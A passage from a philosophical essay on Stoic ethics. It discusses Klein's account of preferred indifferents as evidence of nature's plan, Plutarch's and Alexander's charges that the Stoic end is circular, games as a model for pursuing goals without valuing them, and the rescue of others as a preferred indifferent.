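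Klein's main objection is about justice. The Stoics denied that money is part of happiness so that nobody would have a reason to steal. If money is worth pursuing apart from happiness, people have that reason again. The merchant with the rotten boat still has a reason to keep quiet about the hull. Placing that reason outside happiness does not weaken it, and the Stoics would have to explain why her happiness should always outweigh it.

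Some interpreters answer that selective value disappears when it would conflict with virtue. Klein tests this on a shipwreck in which virtue requires one of two people in the water to give her life-preserver to the other. If her life still has selective value, she has a reason to keep the life-preserver and so to act against virtue. If her life has lost its selective value because virtue requires her to give it up, she must know what virtue requires before she can tell what has value. But the Stoics said people find out what is appropriate by looking at what is preferred.

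Two related proposals make selective value temporary. Brennan calls it "planning value", which a thing has only while it is still in the future. John Cooper calls it "pursuit value" and says that Stoics take every opportunity to secure natural things but do not regret failing. Klein finds such a value mysterious, because what is worth having beforehand should be worth having afterwards too.

This is less mysterious than he suggests. Selective value is a reason to *take* something, so it can lapse, just as a reason to run for a train lapses when the train has gone. But this does not solve the problem in the shipwreck. While the woman is still holding the life-preserver, the rest of her life is ahead of her, and she has as much reason as ever to plan for it.

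Irwin could accept the conflict. Most people would say that the woman has a reason to keep the life-preserver, but acts well because she has a better reason to give it away. This view is sensible, but accepting it means giving up the Stoic hope of showing that there is no reason at all to act unjustly.

### Evidence about what to do

Klein rejects line 4 of the argument, which says that a skill is worth practising because of what it deals with. In his account, the preferred status of health gives a sage a reason to *believe* that nature requires her to look after her health. Her reason for acting is that she wants to live in agreement with nature.

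He compares her to a parent who sees on a mercury thermometer that her child's temperature is dangerously high and drives to the hospital. If anyone asks why, she mentions the thermometer. The reading guides what she does, but she isn't driving there to lower the mercury, and its height doesn't matter to her in itself.

Klein borrows a second comparison from William Paley, an eighteenth-century English theologian. Paley held that right actions are right because God commands them, and that we discover God's commands by asking which actions increase general happiness. So a follower of Paley would think constantly about happiness, even though happiness is not what makes her actions right.

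This explains why an option's selective value disappears when there is better reason to choose something else. Suppose that the woman in the water starts from the general rule that people should preserve their own lives, and thinks it 90 per cent likely that nature requires her to do so now. Then she notices that the man beside her is a doctor whom a whole town depends on, and her estimate falls to 5 per cent. The general rule was good evidence, but she now has better evidence. Similarly, a forecast of rain gives someone no remaining reason to carry an umbrella once she sees a clear sky. If the woman's life had instead been worth 6 units and the doctor's 10, she would have been right to give up the 6, but she would still have lost them.

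The account also allows for a sage who never makes mistakes but doesn't know everything. She cannot know that she will be healthy tomorrow, but she can know that health is likely and that taking a walk is therefore reasonable. If she falls ill, both beliefs were still true.

Klein supports his account with texts that he thinks are free of Academic influence. One is Chrysippus' saying about fated illness. In another, Epictetus says that a good man who could see the future would help along his own disease, death and maiming. Neither passage mentions any remaining reason to prefer health. Chrysippus also spoke of "measuring" the decision to live or die by the natural things, and people use measures to find things out. This evidence is only suggestive. A short saying need not mention reasons that have been outweighed, and a merchant can also measure a voyage by the profit she wants from it. Klein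 calls his account a reconstruction that no source states in full, and he reaches it partly by eliminating the alternatives. Even so, Brennan gave up some of his own positions to accept it.

### Can anyone read nature's plan?

A thermometer is useful because mercury rises with temperature, and people can check this. Klein's sage likewise needs nature to have a plan and health to be reliably connected to it.

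One difficulty is saying what the plan contains. The Stoics believed that everything that happens is part of it. If the sage is trying to work out what will happen, then when she catches a disease that kills 95 per cent of its victims, she should favour dying long before the outcome is certain. But in his saying, Chrysippus stops pursuing health only once he knows the outcome, not when the odds turn against him.

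Alternatively, the plan might tell people what to *try* for. A sage could then go on seeking health even when the odds are twenty to one against getting it. Klein sometimes describes the plan this way, as a set of conditions that nature prescribes for human beings in most cases. On this reading, health looks less like evidence, which can be stronger or weaker, and more like a standing order that applies until the sage knows how things will turn out. The German scholar Adolf Bonhöffer, whom Klein quotes, read Epictetus in roughly this way. Bonhöffer wrote that a person should look after his health because he recognises this as a command of God, not for the benefit he is likely to get from it.

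A standing order would still answer Carneades, since a soldier can have a reason to take a hill without caring about the hill. But it raises the question of why Zeus gave the order. Paley explained God's commands by saying that God is benevolent and wants people to be happy. In his theory, what reveals God's will is also what God values. If the Stoics say the same about health, then Zeus wants people to be healthy because health is good for them, which contradicts the doctrine of indifferents. If Zeus has no reason, the order is arbitrary, and it is hard to see why obeying it counts as wisdom.

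Klein answers that goodness belongs to the order of the whole. He uses the Stoic image of an arch, whose strength and beauty do not belong to any single stone. A person's health could then have a place in a good universe without being good for that person. This is coherent and probably the best reply available to the Stoics. But they would still have to explain, as a mason can for a stone in an arch, why the universe needs people to seek health and why it so often needs them to fail.

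The account also cannot easily do without Zeus. In White's similar interpretation, the sage performs each action because it fits into a coherent pattern of conduct, and is indifferent to it under any narrower description, such as "honouring one's parents". White treats the connection between this pattern and how the universe works as a separate question. But coherence alone does not favour health, since a person could select sickness just as consistently. Something has to make one pattern right and the other wrong, and for the Stoics this was nature, which they believed was rational and good.

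Someone who does not share that belief cannot use Klein's reply to Carneades. She could agree with Antiochus that health adds to happiness, and accept that her happiness depends partly on luck. Or she could follow Irwin and hold that her happiness depends on virtue alone, while conceding that some things are worth pursuing for reasons unrelated to her happiness. She would then have to admit that people who give away a life-preserver give up something they had good reason to keep.

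## Plutarch and Alexander: is the Stoic end circular?

Diogenes of Babylon defined the end as reasoning well in selecting things that accord with nature. Plutarch thought this definition was ridiculous, back to front and circular. He did not separate these three complaints, but they need different answers.

Plutarch raises his objections to the Stoic end in *On Common Conceptions*, a dialogue in his *Moralia*. One speaker wants to retaliate against Stoic friends who have insulted the Academy, so Diadumenus helps him by testing Stoic doctrines against the notions everyone has of goodness and benefit. The Stoics could hardly object to this test, since they claimed to build their own philosophy on such notions and accused rival schools of violating them.

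### Odysseus and the rubbish

Diadumenus starts with the care people take of their possessions (1069A–C). A rich man buys keys and guards his storerooms, which is sensible because the contents are useful. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus uses a knot he learned from Circe to secure his gifts from King Alcinous, which include tripods, clothes and gold. If he had instead collected litter and stones, tied them up just as carefully, and thought that this was happiness, nobody would envy him. Yet Diadumenus says the Stoics place happiness in the careful selection and guarding of useless things.

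The example depends on the two senses of "indifferent". Litter is like the number of hairs on a head, which gives nobody a reason to do anything, whereas gold has selective value. A Stoic can agree that the man with the stones is a fool, because he has selected badly, and add that the real Odysseus had a good reason to tie his knot. Plutarch knew about this distinction, since shortly afterwards he complains that the Stoics call the same things "unbeneficial" and yet "useful".

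A more careful version of the complaint is harder to answer. A trainee surgeon may spend an hour carefully stitching a pig's foot, though the foot itself doesn't matter, because of the patients she will treat later. For a Stoic, those patients' recovery is not a good either, so her care must be worth taking for some other reason. An essay that survives under Alexander's name, the twentieth piece in the *Mantissa* ("supplement"), argues that if having the things selected contributes nothing to the end, selecting them is "empty and vain". Sharples (2000), in *The Sufficiency of Virtue for Happiness*, argues that many of the essay's objections misrepresent the Stoics, but he treats this one as a disagreement that no clarification of their position would remove.

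### Health for the sake of the drug

Plutarch next says that the Stoics have reversed means and end (1071B–E). He likens them to someone who claims that an archer does everything he can in order to have done everything he can, and not in order to hit the mark. Diadumenus calls this a monstrous riddle and compares it to health. People take walks, do voice exercises and swallow drugs for their health, but on the Stoic view, he says, they must be healthy for the sake of the walks and the drugs. They would digest their food in order to take a well-timed walk, and nature would have made health for the sake of hellebore, a plant that doctors used as a drug.

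The Stoics did deny that shooting well gets its value from hitting the target, but it does not follow that the hit is for the sake of the shooting. Similarly, a witness may tell the truth in court because honesty requires it, rather than to get a conviction, without supposing that convictions exist to give witnesses a chance to be honest.

Plutarch had some excuse for the inference, because the Stoics said that everything else is for the sake of the end. If people pursue health, and everything they pursue is for the sake of pursuing well, then health seems to be for the sake of its own pursuit. A Stoic could answer that the end is what everything else is rightly *done* for, so the claim covers only actions. A patient takes a drug in order to act well, but being healthy is not an action, so she does not have to say what she is being healthy for.

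The archer example still supports the Stoics less than they might hope. White points out that real archers want to hit their targets and wait for gusts of wind to pass, and he suggests trying to persuade a golfer whose ball has blown into a pond that only his form matters. The waiting is weak evidence against the Stoics, since Cato's archer would also wait as part of doing everything he can. The golfer's annoyance is better evidence that ordinary attitudes support Plutarch.

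Diadumenus allows his opponents one reply, that "rationally" describes the pursuit and not the attainment. A patient can pursue health sensibly or foolishly, but once she recovers, she just has it. If the good lies in being rational, it must lie in the pursuit. He answers that a pursuit is rational only if getting the object has some bearing on the goal. Otherwise the patient is making a great effort to get something that is neither grand nor blissful to have. This is a much better argument than the one about hellebore, and it leads to the charge of circularity.

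### Writing out the circle

Plutarch makes this charge in two ways. In the shorter version, an exchange between the speakers defines the good as prudence and prudence as knowledge of goods (1072B). Plato had already complained in the *Republic* about people who identify the good with knowledge and, when asked what the knowledge is about, can only say "the good".

Plutarch uses this kind of argument against Chrysippus, who had himself used it against Aristo. Aristo said that the good is indifference to whatever is neither good nor bad. Chrysippus objected that nobody can form the idea of such indifference without already having an idea of good and bad, so Aristo's good would have to exist before itself.

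The Stoics can answer the charge of circularity by separating what "good" means from which things are good. If "good" means beneficial, then "only prudence is good" is a claim about what benefits people, and a person can understand the word before accepting the claim. But this answer works only if "benefit" has its everyday meaning. The Stoics' special sense of benefit refers to virtue, which is prudence, so using it would make the account circular again.

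The longer version (1072C–F) concerns the definition of the end:

1. The end is to select rationally among the things that accord with nature.
2. A selection is rational only if it serves an end.
3. There is only one end.
4. So a selection is rational only if it serves the end of selecting rationally.

Line 4 is consistent and may even be true, but it rules nothing out. Suppose that serving the end is also enough to make a selection rational, and let R be the set of rational selections. A selection then belongs to R if and only if it serves the aim of making selections that belong to R. Take a woman with a fever who can either drink her medicine or pour it away.

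| Suppose R contains | Drinking it serves the end | Pouring it away serves the end | Does this fit the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| drinking it | yes | no | yes |
| pouring it away | no | yes | yes |

Both rows fit the definition, so she cannot use it to decide what to do. If "rational" is defined only in terms of the end, the definition is viciously circular.

The Stoics had another source of content, because they thought nature ranks health above sickness whether or not anyone is selecting anything. With that ranking in place, the account runs in one direction:

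1. Nature ranks health above sickness, sight above blindness, and so on.
2. A selection is rational if it is the best way, given what the agent knows, of pursuing what nature ranks higher.
3. The end is to select rationally.

Each line relies only on the lines above it, and together they show that the woman should drink her medicine. A librarian whose whole aim is to shelve books correctly is in the same position, because the alphabet, not her aim, determines what "correctly" means.

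Sharples, following Gisela Striker, also says the charge of circularity is wrong. Striker holds that the Stoics did not *define* the end as a certain choice among indifferents, though Diogenes and Antipater described it that way. Plutarch himself reports that some people thought the argument applied only to Antipater, who had resorted to verbal ingenuity under pressure from Carneades.

Plutarch also draws a more absurd conclusion, that the goal is to behave rationally in selecting things that have value for behaving rationally. This requires the premise that natural things have their value in relation to the goal. No Stoic in the dialogue grants it; Diadumenus continues once his friend, when asked, says he believes so. Harold Cherniss, the editor, remarks that the Stoics denied that natural things contribute to happiness.

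### Does the ranking make health good again?

Plutarch asks what could be rational about selecting things that are not useful or valuable at all. C. C. W. Taylor, whom Klein quotes, gives a modern form of this objection. Taylor argues that a choice is rational because of its content, as the kind of choice most likely to promote the agent's ends, and never because of its form alone. If it is rational to choose natural things, then they must be good independently of the choice, and people must choose them for that reason.

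This does not follow from the ranking alone. A librarian shelves Austen before Brontë without thinking that Austen is better. But librarians use alphabetical order because it helps readers find books. If no reader were ever going to come, her careful shelving would seem almost as pointless as tying Odysseus' knot around a bundle of stones.

A Stoic therefore has to say why anyone should follow nature's ranking. If the reason is that health is good for people, the doctrine of indifferents is false. If the reason is that following the ranking is virtuous, the account is circular again, because the ranking was supposed to explain which selections are virtuous. The remaining answer is that nature is itself rational and good, and living well means agreeing with it. That answer avoids the circularity, but it brings back the question of why Zeus would want people to seek health.

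So the charge of circularity fails against a Stoic who believes in providence. It is much more damaging to someone who gives up providence but keeps the rest of Stoicism, because she needs another source for the ranking of indifferents.

### The sage and the oil-flask

In Book 4 of *On Ends* (section 30), Cicero reports a Stoic claim that seems to concede the whole dispute. Offer a sage a life of virtue, or the same life with an oil-flask or a flesh-brush thrown in. The Stoics said that the sage would take the life with the extra item but would be no happier for having it. The critics' argument can be put like this:

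1. The sage would take virtue with a flask over virtue alone.
2. A wise person takes one life over another only if it is happier.
3. So the flask adds to happiness.

*Mantissa* 20 has a similar argument, but about things such as health, and concludes that the sage must need them. John Rist noticed that the Greek word for "need" here, *chreia*, can also mean "use". The sage's choice of health shows at most that health has some use, not that he needs it.

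Sharples offers the Stoics a bolder reply, that nobody could face this choice. Virtue consists in selecting correctly, so a sage cannot treat her virtue as settled while deciding whether to take the flask.

| | She takes the flask | She leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| Taking it is appropriate | virtue and a flask | no virtue and no flask |
| Leaving it is appropriate | a flask without virtue | virtue without a flask |

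She does not choose between virtue with a flask and virtue without one in either row. Sharples adds that if both options are equally appropriate, the Stoics need not say which she will pick. He accepts that this makes virtue very demanding. Suppose a man jumps into a raging river to save someone from drowning when he could have thrown a lifebelt with the same chance of success. Saving the other man was appropriate, but risking his own life was not, so for a Stoic he did not act virtuously.

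This settles the choice but leaves the underlying problem. Suppose two sages set out for the baths, each having rightly packed a flask, and a thief steals one of the flasks on the way. The two women are equally virtuous, but only one has what both set out to have. If a Stoic says that the situation of the woman who still has her flask is preferable, the Stoic must give up line 2 and accept that some preferences rest on something other than happiness, as they do on Irwin's account. Klein's account of indifferents as evidence handles the theft more easily. Each sage packed her flask because nature seemed to require it, and once a flask is gone, its owner has no reason left to wish that things had turned out otherwise.

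Cicero thought the flask example was a joke, since nobody would bother about a flask. He said pain was a fairer test, because even a sage on the way to the rack would not look like someone who had lost a flask. He is right that such a trivial item makes the doctrine look easier to believe than it is. But the sage's expression does not show whether pain is an evil. The Stoics allowed that a sage might turn pale, and Cicero's other evidence, that she would have to summon her courage, shows only that the rack is harder to face than the loss of a flask.

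### What the critics believed instead

Plutarch preferred the older view he found in Aristotle, Theophrastus, Xenocrates and Polemo (1069E–1070A). They counted natural things as goods, added virtue to make proper use of each, and held that these together make up a complete life. For them a selection is rational because the thing selected is good, so their account is not circular. Plutarch also says that these men lived as they taught, whereas the Stoics clung to health and money while calling them useless. Boys-Stones, in *The Aim and Composition of Plutarch's de Stoicorum repugnantiis*, a study of a companion work, argues that Plutarch took his arguments from the sceptical Academy but used them to support his own Platonism.

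Alexander was an Aristotelian, and *Alessandro di Afrodisia, Mantissa 20. Strategie argomentative contro l'etica stoica* (Molina, 2006) finds that his essay relies on Aristotle's division of goods into those of the soul, those of the body and external ones. On this view, happiness is virtuous *activity*, and people need health and money as instruments for it, just as a piper who knows how to play still needs a pipe. But the essay also defines happiness as "fullness of good things", a definition that goes back to the Peripatetic Critolaus. The two ideas are compatible but give different reasons for pitying a woman who goes blind. If sight is an instrument, she is worse off because she can no longer perform some fine actions, whereas if it is part of happiness, she is worse off simply because she cannot see.

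Molina thinks that one group of arguments in the essay works even on Stoic assumptions. To select well, a person needs sound senses and a sound mind, and these depend on the body. Chrysippus conceded that a sage could lose her virtue through drunkenness or melancholia, and Sharples complains that the essay ignores this concession. The concession helps the critics, because it makes keeping virtue depend on health, which the Stoics had excluded from happiness largely so that happiness would not depend on luck. Virtue could still be enough for happiness while it lasted, since a sage who went mad would lose both together.

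### How far to trust them

Plutarch is fairly reliable when he quotes. He names the books he uses, and tells his friend that the third book of Chrysippus' *On Justice* is available everywhere, so a Stoic reader could have checked. He is less reliable about whose view he is refuting. Cherniss notes that at 1071A Plutarch seems to have merged Diogenes' definition of the end with Antipater's, and other scholars have read this whole part of the dialogue as Carneades' attack on Antipater.

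The text is also damaged. The second line of the circle comes from a sentence saying that a selection is not rational unless it serves some goal, but the manuscripts lack the second negative, which the scholar Méziriac supplied. He was surely right, because Plutarch says he is repeating an earlier point and the argument makes no sense otherwise.

Even the authorship of *Mantissa* 20 is uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alexander of Aphrodisias* allows that pupils or collaborators may have written some of the short essays under his name, and Sharples suggests that collections of arguments like this one may have been exercises for an audience that already agreed. The oldest manuscript numbers 37 separate arguments in the essay. The essay names the Stoics only once, alongside Epicurus, whose position it states in Stoic vocabulary.

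Molina treats Alexander as the essay's author and shows how he slants the argument against the Stoics while getting their terms right. Alexander reports only Diogenes' definition of the end, the Stoic definition most open to attack. He compares virtue to medicine and navigation, whose results lie outside the skill, and leaves out the comparisons with acting and dancing that Cato preferred. Sharples asks whether the Stoics ever said what the essay has them say about choosing virtue with health over virtue alone. For the oil-flask example, Sharples cites only Cicero, who was arguing against the Stoics.

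## Games as a model: playing to win without valuing the win

Plutarch mocked the Stoics for taking care over things that, on their own theory, were as useless as a bundle of stones. Yet people take great care over worthless things whenever they play a game. A basketball player may practise for years to get a ball through a hoop, though nobody thinks the world is better when more balls go through hoops.

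### Careful about the play, indifferent to the ball

The Stoics themselves used games as a model. In *How magnanimity is consistent with care* (*Discourses* 2.5), Epictetus asks how a person can be careful with external things and still calm about losing them. He first recommends imitating dice players. The dice and counters are indifferent and nobody knows what the next throw will be, but using the throw well is up to the player. Similarly, good ball players care about throwing and catching the ball, which is where they show their skill and speed, and do not think of the ball itself as good or bad. A player who throws or catches in a panic can't see what is coming next. Epictetus adds that people who shout "Throw!" and "Don't throw!" are quarrelling, not playing. Robertson (2019), in *Stoicism as a Ball Game*, takes the shouts to be aimed at someone who clings to the ball when he should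 pass it.

Epictetus' model player is Socrates, on trial for his life. His accusers said that he denied the gods but introduced new divine beings, or *daimones*. Socrates asked whether such beings were not the children of gods, and whether anyone could believe in mules but not in asses. Epictetus says the ball in this game was prison, exile, poison, and the prospect of leaving his children orphans, and Socrates still handled it in good form. When a defendant gets off, most people congratulate him, but a good judge of the matter first asks whether he did something dishonourable to escape.

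Socrates is a better example of indifference to the result than of trying hard for it. In Plato's *Apology*, after the jury convicts him, he proposes free public meals as his penalty. Begging for his life would have been dishonourable, but other honourable proposals would have given him a better chance of staying alive.

Chrysippus had used a ball game some three centuries earlier, as Seneca reports in *On Benefits* (2.17), though his subject was giving and receiving. A good player throws differently to a distant partner than to a near one, and guides the ball gently into a beginner's hands. A giver should likewise suit the gift to the person. If the ball drops, Chrysippus said, either the thrower or the catcher is at fault. This leaves no room for bad luck, so his version cannot illustrate a blameless failure.

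Seneca deals with that case later (2.32). An opponent argues that a grateful man who has not repaid a favour is like a player who catches well but doesn't throw the ball back. Seneca thinks the analogy is inexact, because ball play depends on the body and gratitude on the mind. But he adds that a delay in the return that isn't the player's fault makes only the game imperfect, not the player.

### What makes a game worth playing

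In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits summed up playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His full definition has three parts. The player pursues a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as crossing a line on a track before anyone else. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, so a 200-metre runner may not cut across the infield. And the player accepts these rules because they make the game possible. A farmer who harvests by hand only because he can't afford a machine is not playing a game.

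Thomas Hurka builds on this definition in his half of *Games and the Good*, a joint paper with Tasioulas. He rejects Aristotle's ranking of products above activities. A golf ball's being in a hole is worth nothing in itself, he argues, so if golf is worth playing, its worth must come from getting the ball there. He thinks this worth lies in the difficulty, and that a player who loves the difficulty for its own sake adds a second good. Tasioulas instead thinks the main good in games is play, not achievement. Neither philosopher thinks the value comes from where the ball ends up.

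Hurka calls it a modern idea that an activity can aim at a goal without getting its value from that goal. Klein argues that the Stoics already had this idea, and that games show the structure of Stoic virtue better than archery does. The goal of a game guides every move but does not give the activity its value, as hitting the target does for an ordinary archer. Similarly, health guides a Stoic's choices without making them good. Klein also draws a parallel with players' motives, since good players care more about playing well than about winning.

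A chess player regularly treats the same thing as a reason for action and as indifferent to whether her life goes well. A threat to her queen is an excellent reason to move it, but her life will go no worse if she loses the queen. This answers the objection, which Vogt lists among the standard ones to the Stoics, that it is irrational to treat things in both ways.

In *Dungeons & Dragons and Stoicism*, Stephens (2026) calls wealth "merely game equipment" for a Stoic, but points out that treasure is vital in the fantasy game because it helps characters survive and grow stronger. Health and money do not help a Stoic win in this way. They are more like the hoop in basketball than like equipment, because she aims at them but they do not make her a better player.

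### Annas' doubts

Julia Annas rejected the sporting model in *The Morality of Happiness* (1993), which Klein quotes. She objects that sports depend on competition, often violent, whereas virtue largely means overcoming competitive and violent impulses. She thinks that modern scholars overlook this because they have fairly gentle sports with rules in mind, and that ancient writers were never tempted by the comparison.

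The historical claim is mistaken. Klein counts at least six passages in which Epictetus compares virtue to skill at a game, besides Chrysippus' game of catch and his footrace. Seneca even used a violent sport in Letter 13. Greek ball play was not always gentle either. The notes in *How are magnanimity and carefulness compatible?*, another translation of Epictetus' chapter, describe a version in which teammates tossed the ball to each other while their opponents tried to get it away.

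Annas' moral point is stronger. One side can win a match only if the other loses, whereas one patient's recovery does not usually harm another patient, and someone who learned how to live from wrestling might treat their neighbours as opponents. In Chrysippus' examples, though, the runner is not allowed to push, and the game of catch has no opponents. Seneca says that people who give in a way that prevents any return are like spiteful players who ruin the game by putting their partner out. Annas' objection therefore counts against some sports as models, but not against the structure that interests Klein.

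### Wanting to win for the sake of the struggle

Not every golfer values a good score. A critic could still say that the score, rather than a ball in a hole, is the product of golf, and that golfers do value it. But C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two ways of playing in *Games and the Art of Agency* (2019) and in the book *Games* (2020). In *achievement play*, a person plays because she values winning or something that winning brings, such as prize money. In *striving play*, she takes on a temporary wish to win for the sake of the struggle.

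Part of Nguyen's evidence is how people behave between games. Nguyen plays racquetball with a spouse of about equal ability, and imagines a professional offering free lessons to only one of them. It would be reasonable to refuse because the lessons would spoil the games, but refusing makes sense only if the player does not value winning as such.

The games Nguyen calls "stupid games" are even clearer examples. In one party game, everyone wears a paper bag and stumbles around trying to pull off the others' bags. The best part is when the last player left has won but keeps groping about without realising it. Such games are funny only if people really try to win, and they are funniest when people fail.

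Nguyen calls the goals of these games *disposable ends*. Before a board game begins, nobody wants green cardboard tokens. During the game, the players may work hard to get them, and afterwards they put them away in a plastic bag.

These cases refute a premise of Carneades' argument, that what a skill deals with is always what makes it worth practising. One counterexample is enough, but it has to be chosen carefully. If Nguyen plays racquetball to stay healthy, Carneades could say that health is the product, so people who play for the sake of playing are clearer counterexamples.

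But refuting Carneades' premise about all skills does not show that wisdom is like a game. He could drop it and argue only that living resembles medicine, which people practise for its results. Games show that the Stoic position is coherent, but the Stoics need a separate argument that it is true.

Hurka's account also supports the Stoics less than Klein suggests, because success still matters on it. He scores achievements roughly: each goal counts for one unit, plus one more for every other goal achieved as a means to it. Suppose that reaching a summit depends on two smaller achievements, each of which depends on two still smaller ones. The four smallest are worth 1 each, the middle two 3 each and the summit 7, for a total of 17. If a storm turns the climber back just below the top, she loses the 7 and keeps 10, however well she climbed. A Stoic would have to give the completed climb and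 the interrupted one the same score. Nguyen's striving player fits the Stoics better, since she can lose and still get everything she wanted from playing.

### When the goal is not a trifle

In a passage from *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* quoted in *How You Play the Game* (2009), Adam Smith says that the Stoics thought of life as a game of great skill mixed with chance. He says the stake in such games is usually a trifle, so a good player who loses by bad luck should be more amused than sad. But health is different from the stake in a game, because an illness such as pneumonia is serious and people don't pursue health for the sake of an interesting contest.

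The Stoics' best reply is that a trivial goal only makes the source of a game's value easier to see. Hurka says much the same about the farmer who harvests by hand. His work may be valuable for its difficulty, but we tend to overlook this because the crop feeds his family. An activity can therefore have value of its own even when much depends on the result.

This reply is sound but incomplete, because the Stoics also have to say that the result adds *nothing* to the value of the activity. Hurka thinks it does add value. He ranks Nelson Mandela's achievement above Garry Kasparov's, and imagines a utopia where people can cure any disease by pushing a button. They could still perform every medical procedure as a game, but this would lack a value that real medicine has. We can't settle this disagreement by looking at games, because they have no important result to compare with the playing.

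The button example also shows how the Stoic differs from Suits' player. A Stoic with a fever would push it. Taking a harder route to health just to have something to overcome would be bad selection, so she is more like the farmer who would rather have the machine. The rules she does accept are moral ones. She won't steal medicine, just as Socrates wouldn't save himself dishonourably. She follows these rules because they are just, not because they make pursuing health more interesting.

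Games also differ from life as the Stoics saw it in where their goals come from. People can reverse a game's goal and play just as happily, as they do in card games where the aim is to lose tricks. The Stoics did not think people could just as well aim at sickness. They said that nature had set the goal, and the comparison with games does not support that claim.

### Leaving the game

People can stop playing a game. Nguyen describes a player's wish to win as a layer on top of her ordinary concerns, which remain in the background. A fire alarm or a text from a friend in distress ends the game. If charades is making the guests miserable, they stop, and it immediately seems pointless to win. Losing is bearable partly because the players can go back to the rest of their lives, which someone who is losing her health cannot do.

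In one of the passages Klein lists (*Discourses* 1.24.20), Epictetus compares leaving life to leaving a game. He reminds his students that the door is open and tells them to be no more timid than children, who say "I won't play any more" when a game stops pleasing them. Anyone who stays, he says, should not complain. The comparison is a poor one, because a child who quits a game goes on living. The Stoics also told people to make this decision by weighing what accords with nature against what does not, which is more like quitting a game because the score is bad than because it has stopped being enjoyable.

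A better reply starts from Nguyen's own definition, which Camp quotes in *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"*. A disposable end is one that a person can drop without "significant damage" to her enduring values or practical identity. By this test, health is a disposable end for a Stoic and for hardly anyone else. If she learns that she won't recover, she can give up that aim and still have the one thing she values. But she must already believe that virtue is the only good, so the comparison describes her calm without giving anyone else a reason to share it.

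Camp also doubts that games are so separate from life. Nguyen assumes a lasting self that takes up temporary goals and later drops them, but Camp argues that Nguyen's own account gives us reason to doubt that such a self exists. If there is no such self, games look more like life, and both look riskier.

### Wanting to win

The hardest difference to explain away is that, according to Nguyen, a striving player must put her real purpose out of her mind during play. If she plays untimed chess for the struggle and keeps that in mind, she has a reason not to play a checkmate she sees, because it would end the struggle. Nguyen describes a ten-year-old who was beating his father badly at Monopoly and kept offering him free cash so that he could bankrupt him again. To avoid playing like this, Nguyen says, people have to treat winning "as if it were a final end" until the game is over.

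A Stoic may not treat recovery as a final end, even for an afternoon, because that would mean holding a false belief about what is good. She also can't call it pretending, because Nguyen argues that a player's wish to win is genuine, unlike a con man's feigned love. Games show that people can try wholeheartedly for something they don't value in the long run, but players may do this through a kind of forgetting that the Stoics ruled out. Klein's claim about motives is therefore weaker than his claim about value. Hurka's example of a player who loved the game for itself is the baseball player Pete Rose, who also wanted intensely to win.

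The Stoics have a good answer to the problem of the unplayed checkmate. The boy drags out the Monopoly game because he wants more fun. A Stoic wants to select correctly, and it would be incorrect to put off a cure to have more chances to be brave. Likewise, a chess player who cared only about playing well would take the checkmate, because avoiding it on purpose is bad chess.

| Player | Attitude to winning during play | What she values overall | Reason to delay an easy win |
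|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement player | wants it | winning, or what it brings | none |
| Striving player | wants it for the time being | the struggle | yes, if she keeps her purpose in mind |
| Stoic player | selects it without desiring it | playing correctly | none |

The Stoic player can therefore remember what she values throughout the game without playing oddly. Whether she would play as *hard* is a psychological question. Epictetus admits that it is difficult to combine the care of someone devoted to material things with the steadiness of someone who disregards them, but he insists that it is possible. Ridge similarly argues in *Illusory attitudes and the playful stoic* that competing in earnest and being playful are in psychological tension but do not contradict each other.

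Real athletes face the same difficulty. *A Closer Look at ‘Sophisticated Stoicism’*, a reply to two philosophers of sport, finds a paradox in the idea of a Stoic competitor, because she must be indifferent to winning yet attached enough to sport to learn virtue from it. A Stoic could answer that she selects training, as she selects health, and needs no further attachment. Athletes who compete fiercely and lose cheerfully would not prove her right, because spectators could not tell them apart from players who want desperately to win until the final whistle and then stop wanting it.

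## Other people's welfare as a preferred indifferent

A lifeguard who stays calm about a drowned child is harder to admire than an athlete who stays calm about losing, but the Stoics had to judge the two results in the same way. If life and health are indifferent for the person who has them, drowning is not an evil for the child and being rescued is not a good. The Stoics still thought that justice requires people to try to rescue the child. Marcus Aurelius (*Meditations* 5.36) advised helping people as far as you can, even when their loss concerns indifferent things, but not imagining that the loss is a harm. Seregin (2019), in *Stoicism and the Impossibility of Social Morality*, finds this advice oddly inconsistent. He asks why saving people from a loss should count as help if the loss isn't a harm.

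### What a sage wishes for other people

The Stoic distinction between selecting and choosing applies to other people's lives as well as one's own. As Klein notes, preferred things are things to pursue for oneself or for others, so a sage will select food, safety and survival for a stranger's child. But she can *wish* only virtue for the child, because wishing, in the strict sense, is a rational desire for something good. The Stoics counted goodwill among the sage's good feelings, and defined it as wishing good things for another person for that person's own sake.

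This is why Klein's rational doctor works for the cure without desiring it. A doctor who desired it would have what Klein calls a "pathological motivation", because she would falsely believe that the cure was good. Aristotle, by contrast, thought a doctor could rationally wish to heal someone, though he agreed that she cannot *decide* to, because healing is not up to her. He also held that we praise people for their decisions and not for results they don't control, although a virtuous action that succeeds is more worth choosing than a good intention alone. On his view, a doctor can reasonably regret a death that was not her fault.

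Klein also claims, more broadly, that no rational desire can aim at an end one cannot bring about oneself. The definition of goodwill counts against this, since another person's virtue is not up to the sage. His conclusion about the doctor still holds, because a cure is not a good.

Goodwill does little, however, to explain why the sage would rescue a drowning four-year-old. The Stoics thought there had been very few sages or none, so the child will almost certainly grow up foolish and, by Stoic standards, unhappy. Survival would give her only a slight chance of becoming virtuous, so goodwill alone gives the sage hardly any reason to prefer a long life for her to a short one. The reason to rescue her has to come from the selective value of her life.

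### Two rescuers

Suppose a boy falls off a harbour wall, and Anna and Clara, who swim equally well, jump in after him. They search the water together, bring him up and try to revive him until the ambulance crew takes over. He dies that night. Anna wanted him to live. Clara, a Stoic, selected his survival as a preferred indifferent, but wanted only to have tried well.

In the water, Anna and Clara may be thinking the same things. To try well, Clara has to watch the current and the place where the boy went under, rather than think about trying. If a stronger swimmer turned up and only one person could fit between the boats, both women would let him go first. Anna would do so because he had a better chance of reaching the boy, and Clara because keeping the place for herself would be a bad way of trying to save the boy.

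Anna and Clara are more likely to differ over when to stop. Anna may keep diving after there is no hope left, and drown. Clara will stop when she judges that another dive is no longer appropriate, which is sensible, but she may judge this too early. Lowering her standards can't help Anna, because it doesn't change whether the boy is alive. But Clara has to judge whether she has tried well, and a cold and frightened swimmer will be tempted to decide that she has done everything she could. A sage would never decide this too early, but other people might, so a lifeguard service with Stoic staff would be wise to fix the length of a search in advance.

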